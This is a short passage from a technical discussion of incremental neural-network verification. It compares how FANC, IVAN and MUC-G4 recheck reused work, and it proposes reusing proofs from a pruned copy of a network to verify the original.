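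They used their own basic solver as the baseline so that another verifier's search strategy would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that the solver's overall performance may be unsatisfactory, so these speedups do not show that MUC-G4 would beat α,β-CROWN.

FANC, IVAN and MUC-G4 all recheck on the new network whatever they reuse, so their proofs do not depend on a bound on d. The same should hold when a verifier reuses work from a pruned copy to check the original. For example, if pruning only set weights to zero and left every neuron in place, a verifier could prove the copy robust and then start its search of the original from the copy's final subproblems. The copy would then help with proofs as well as counterexamples, but none of the three papers tests this.
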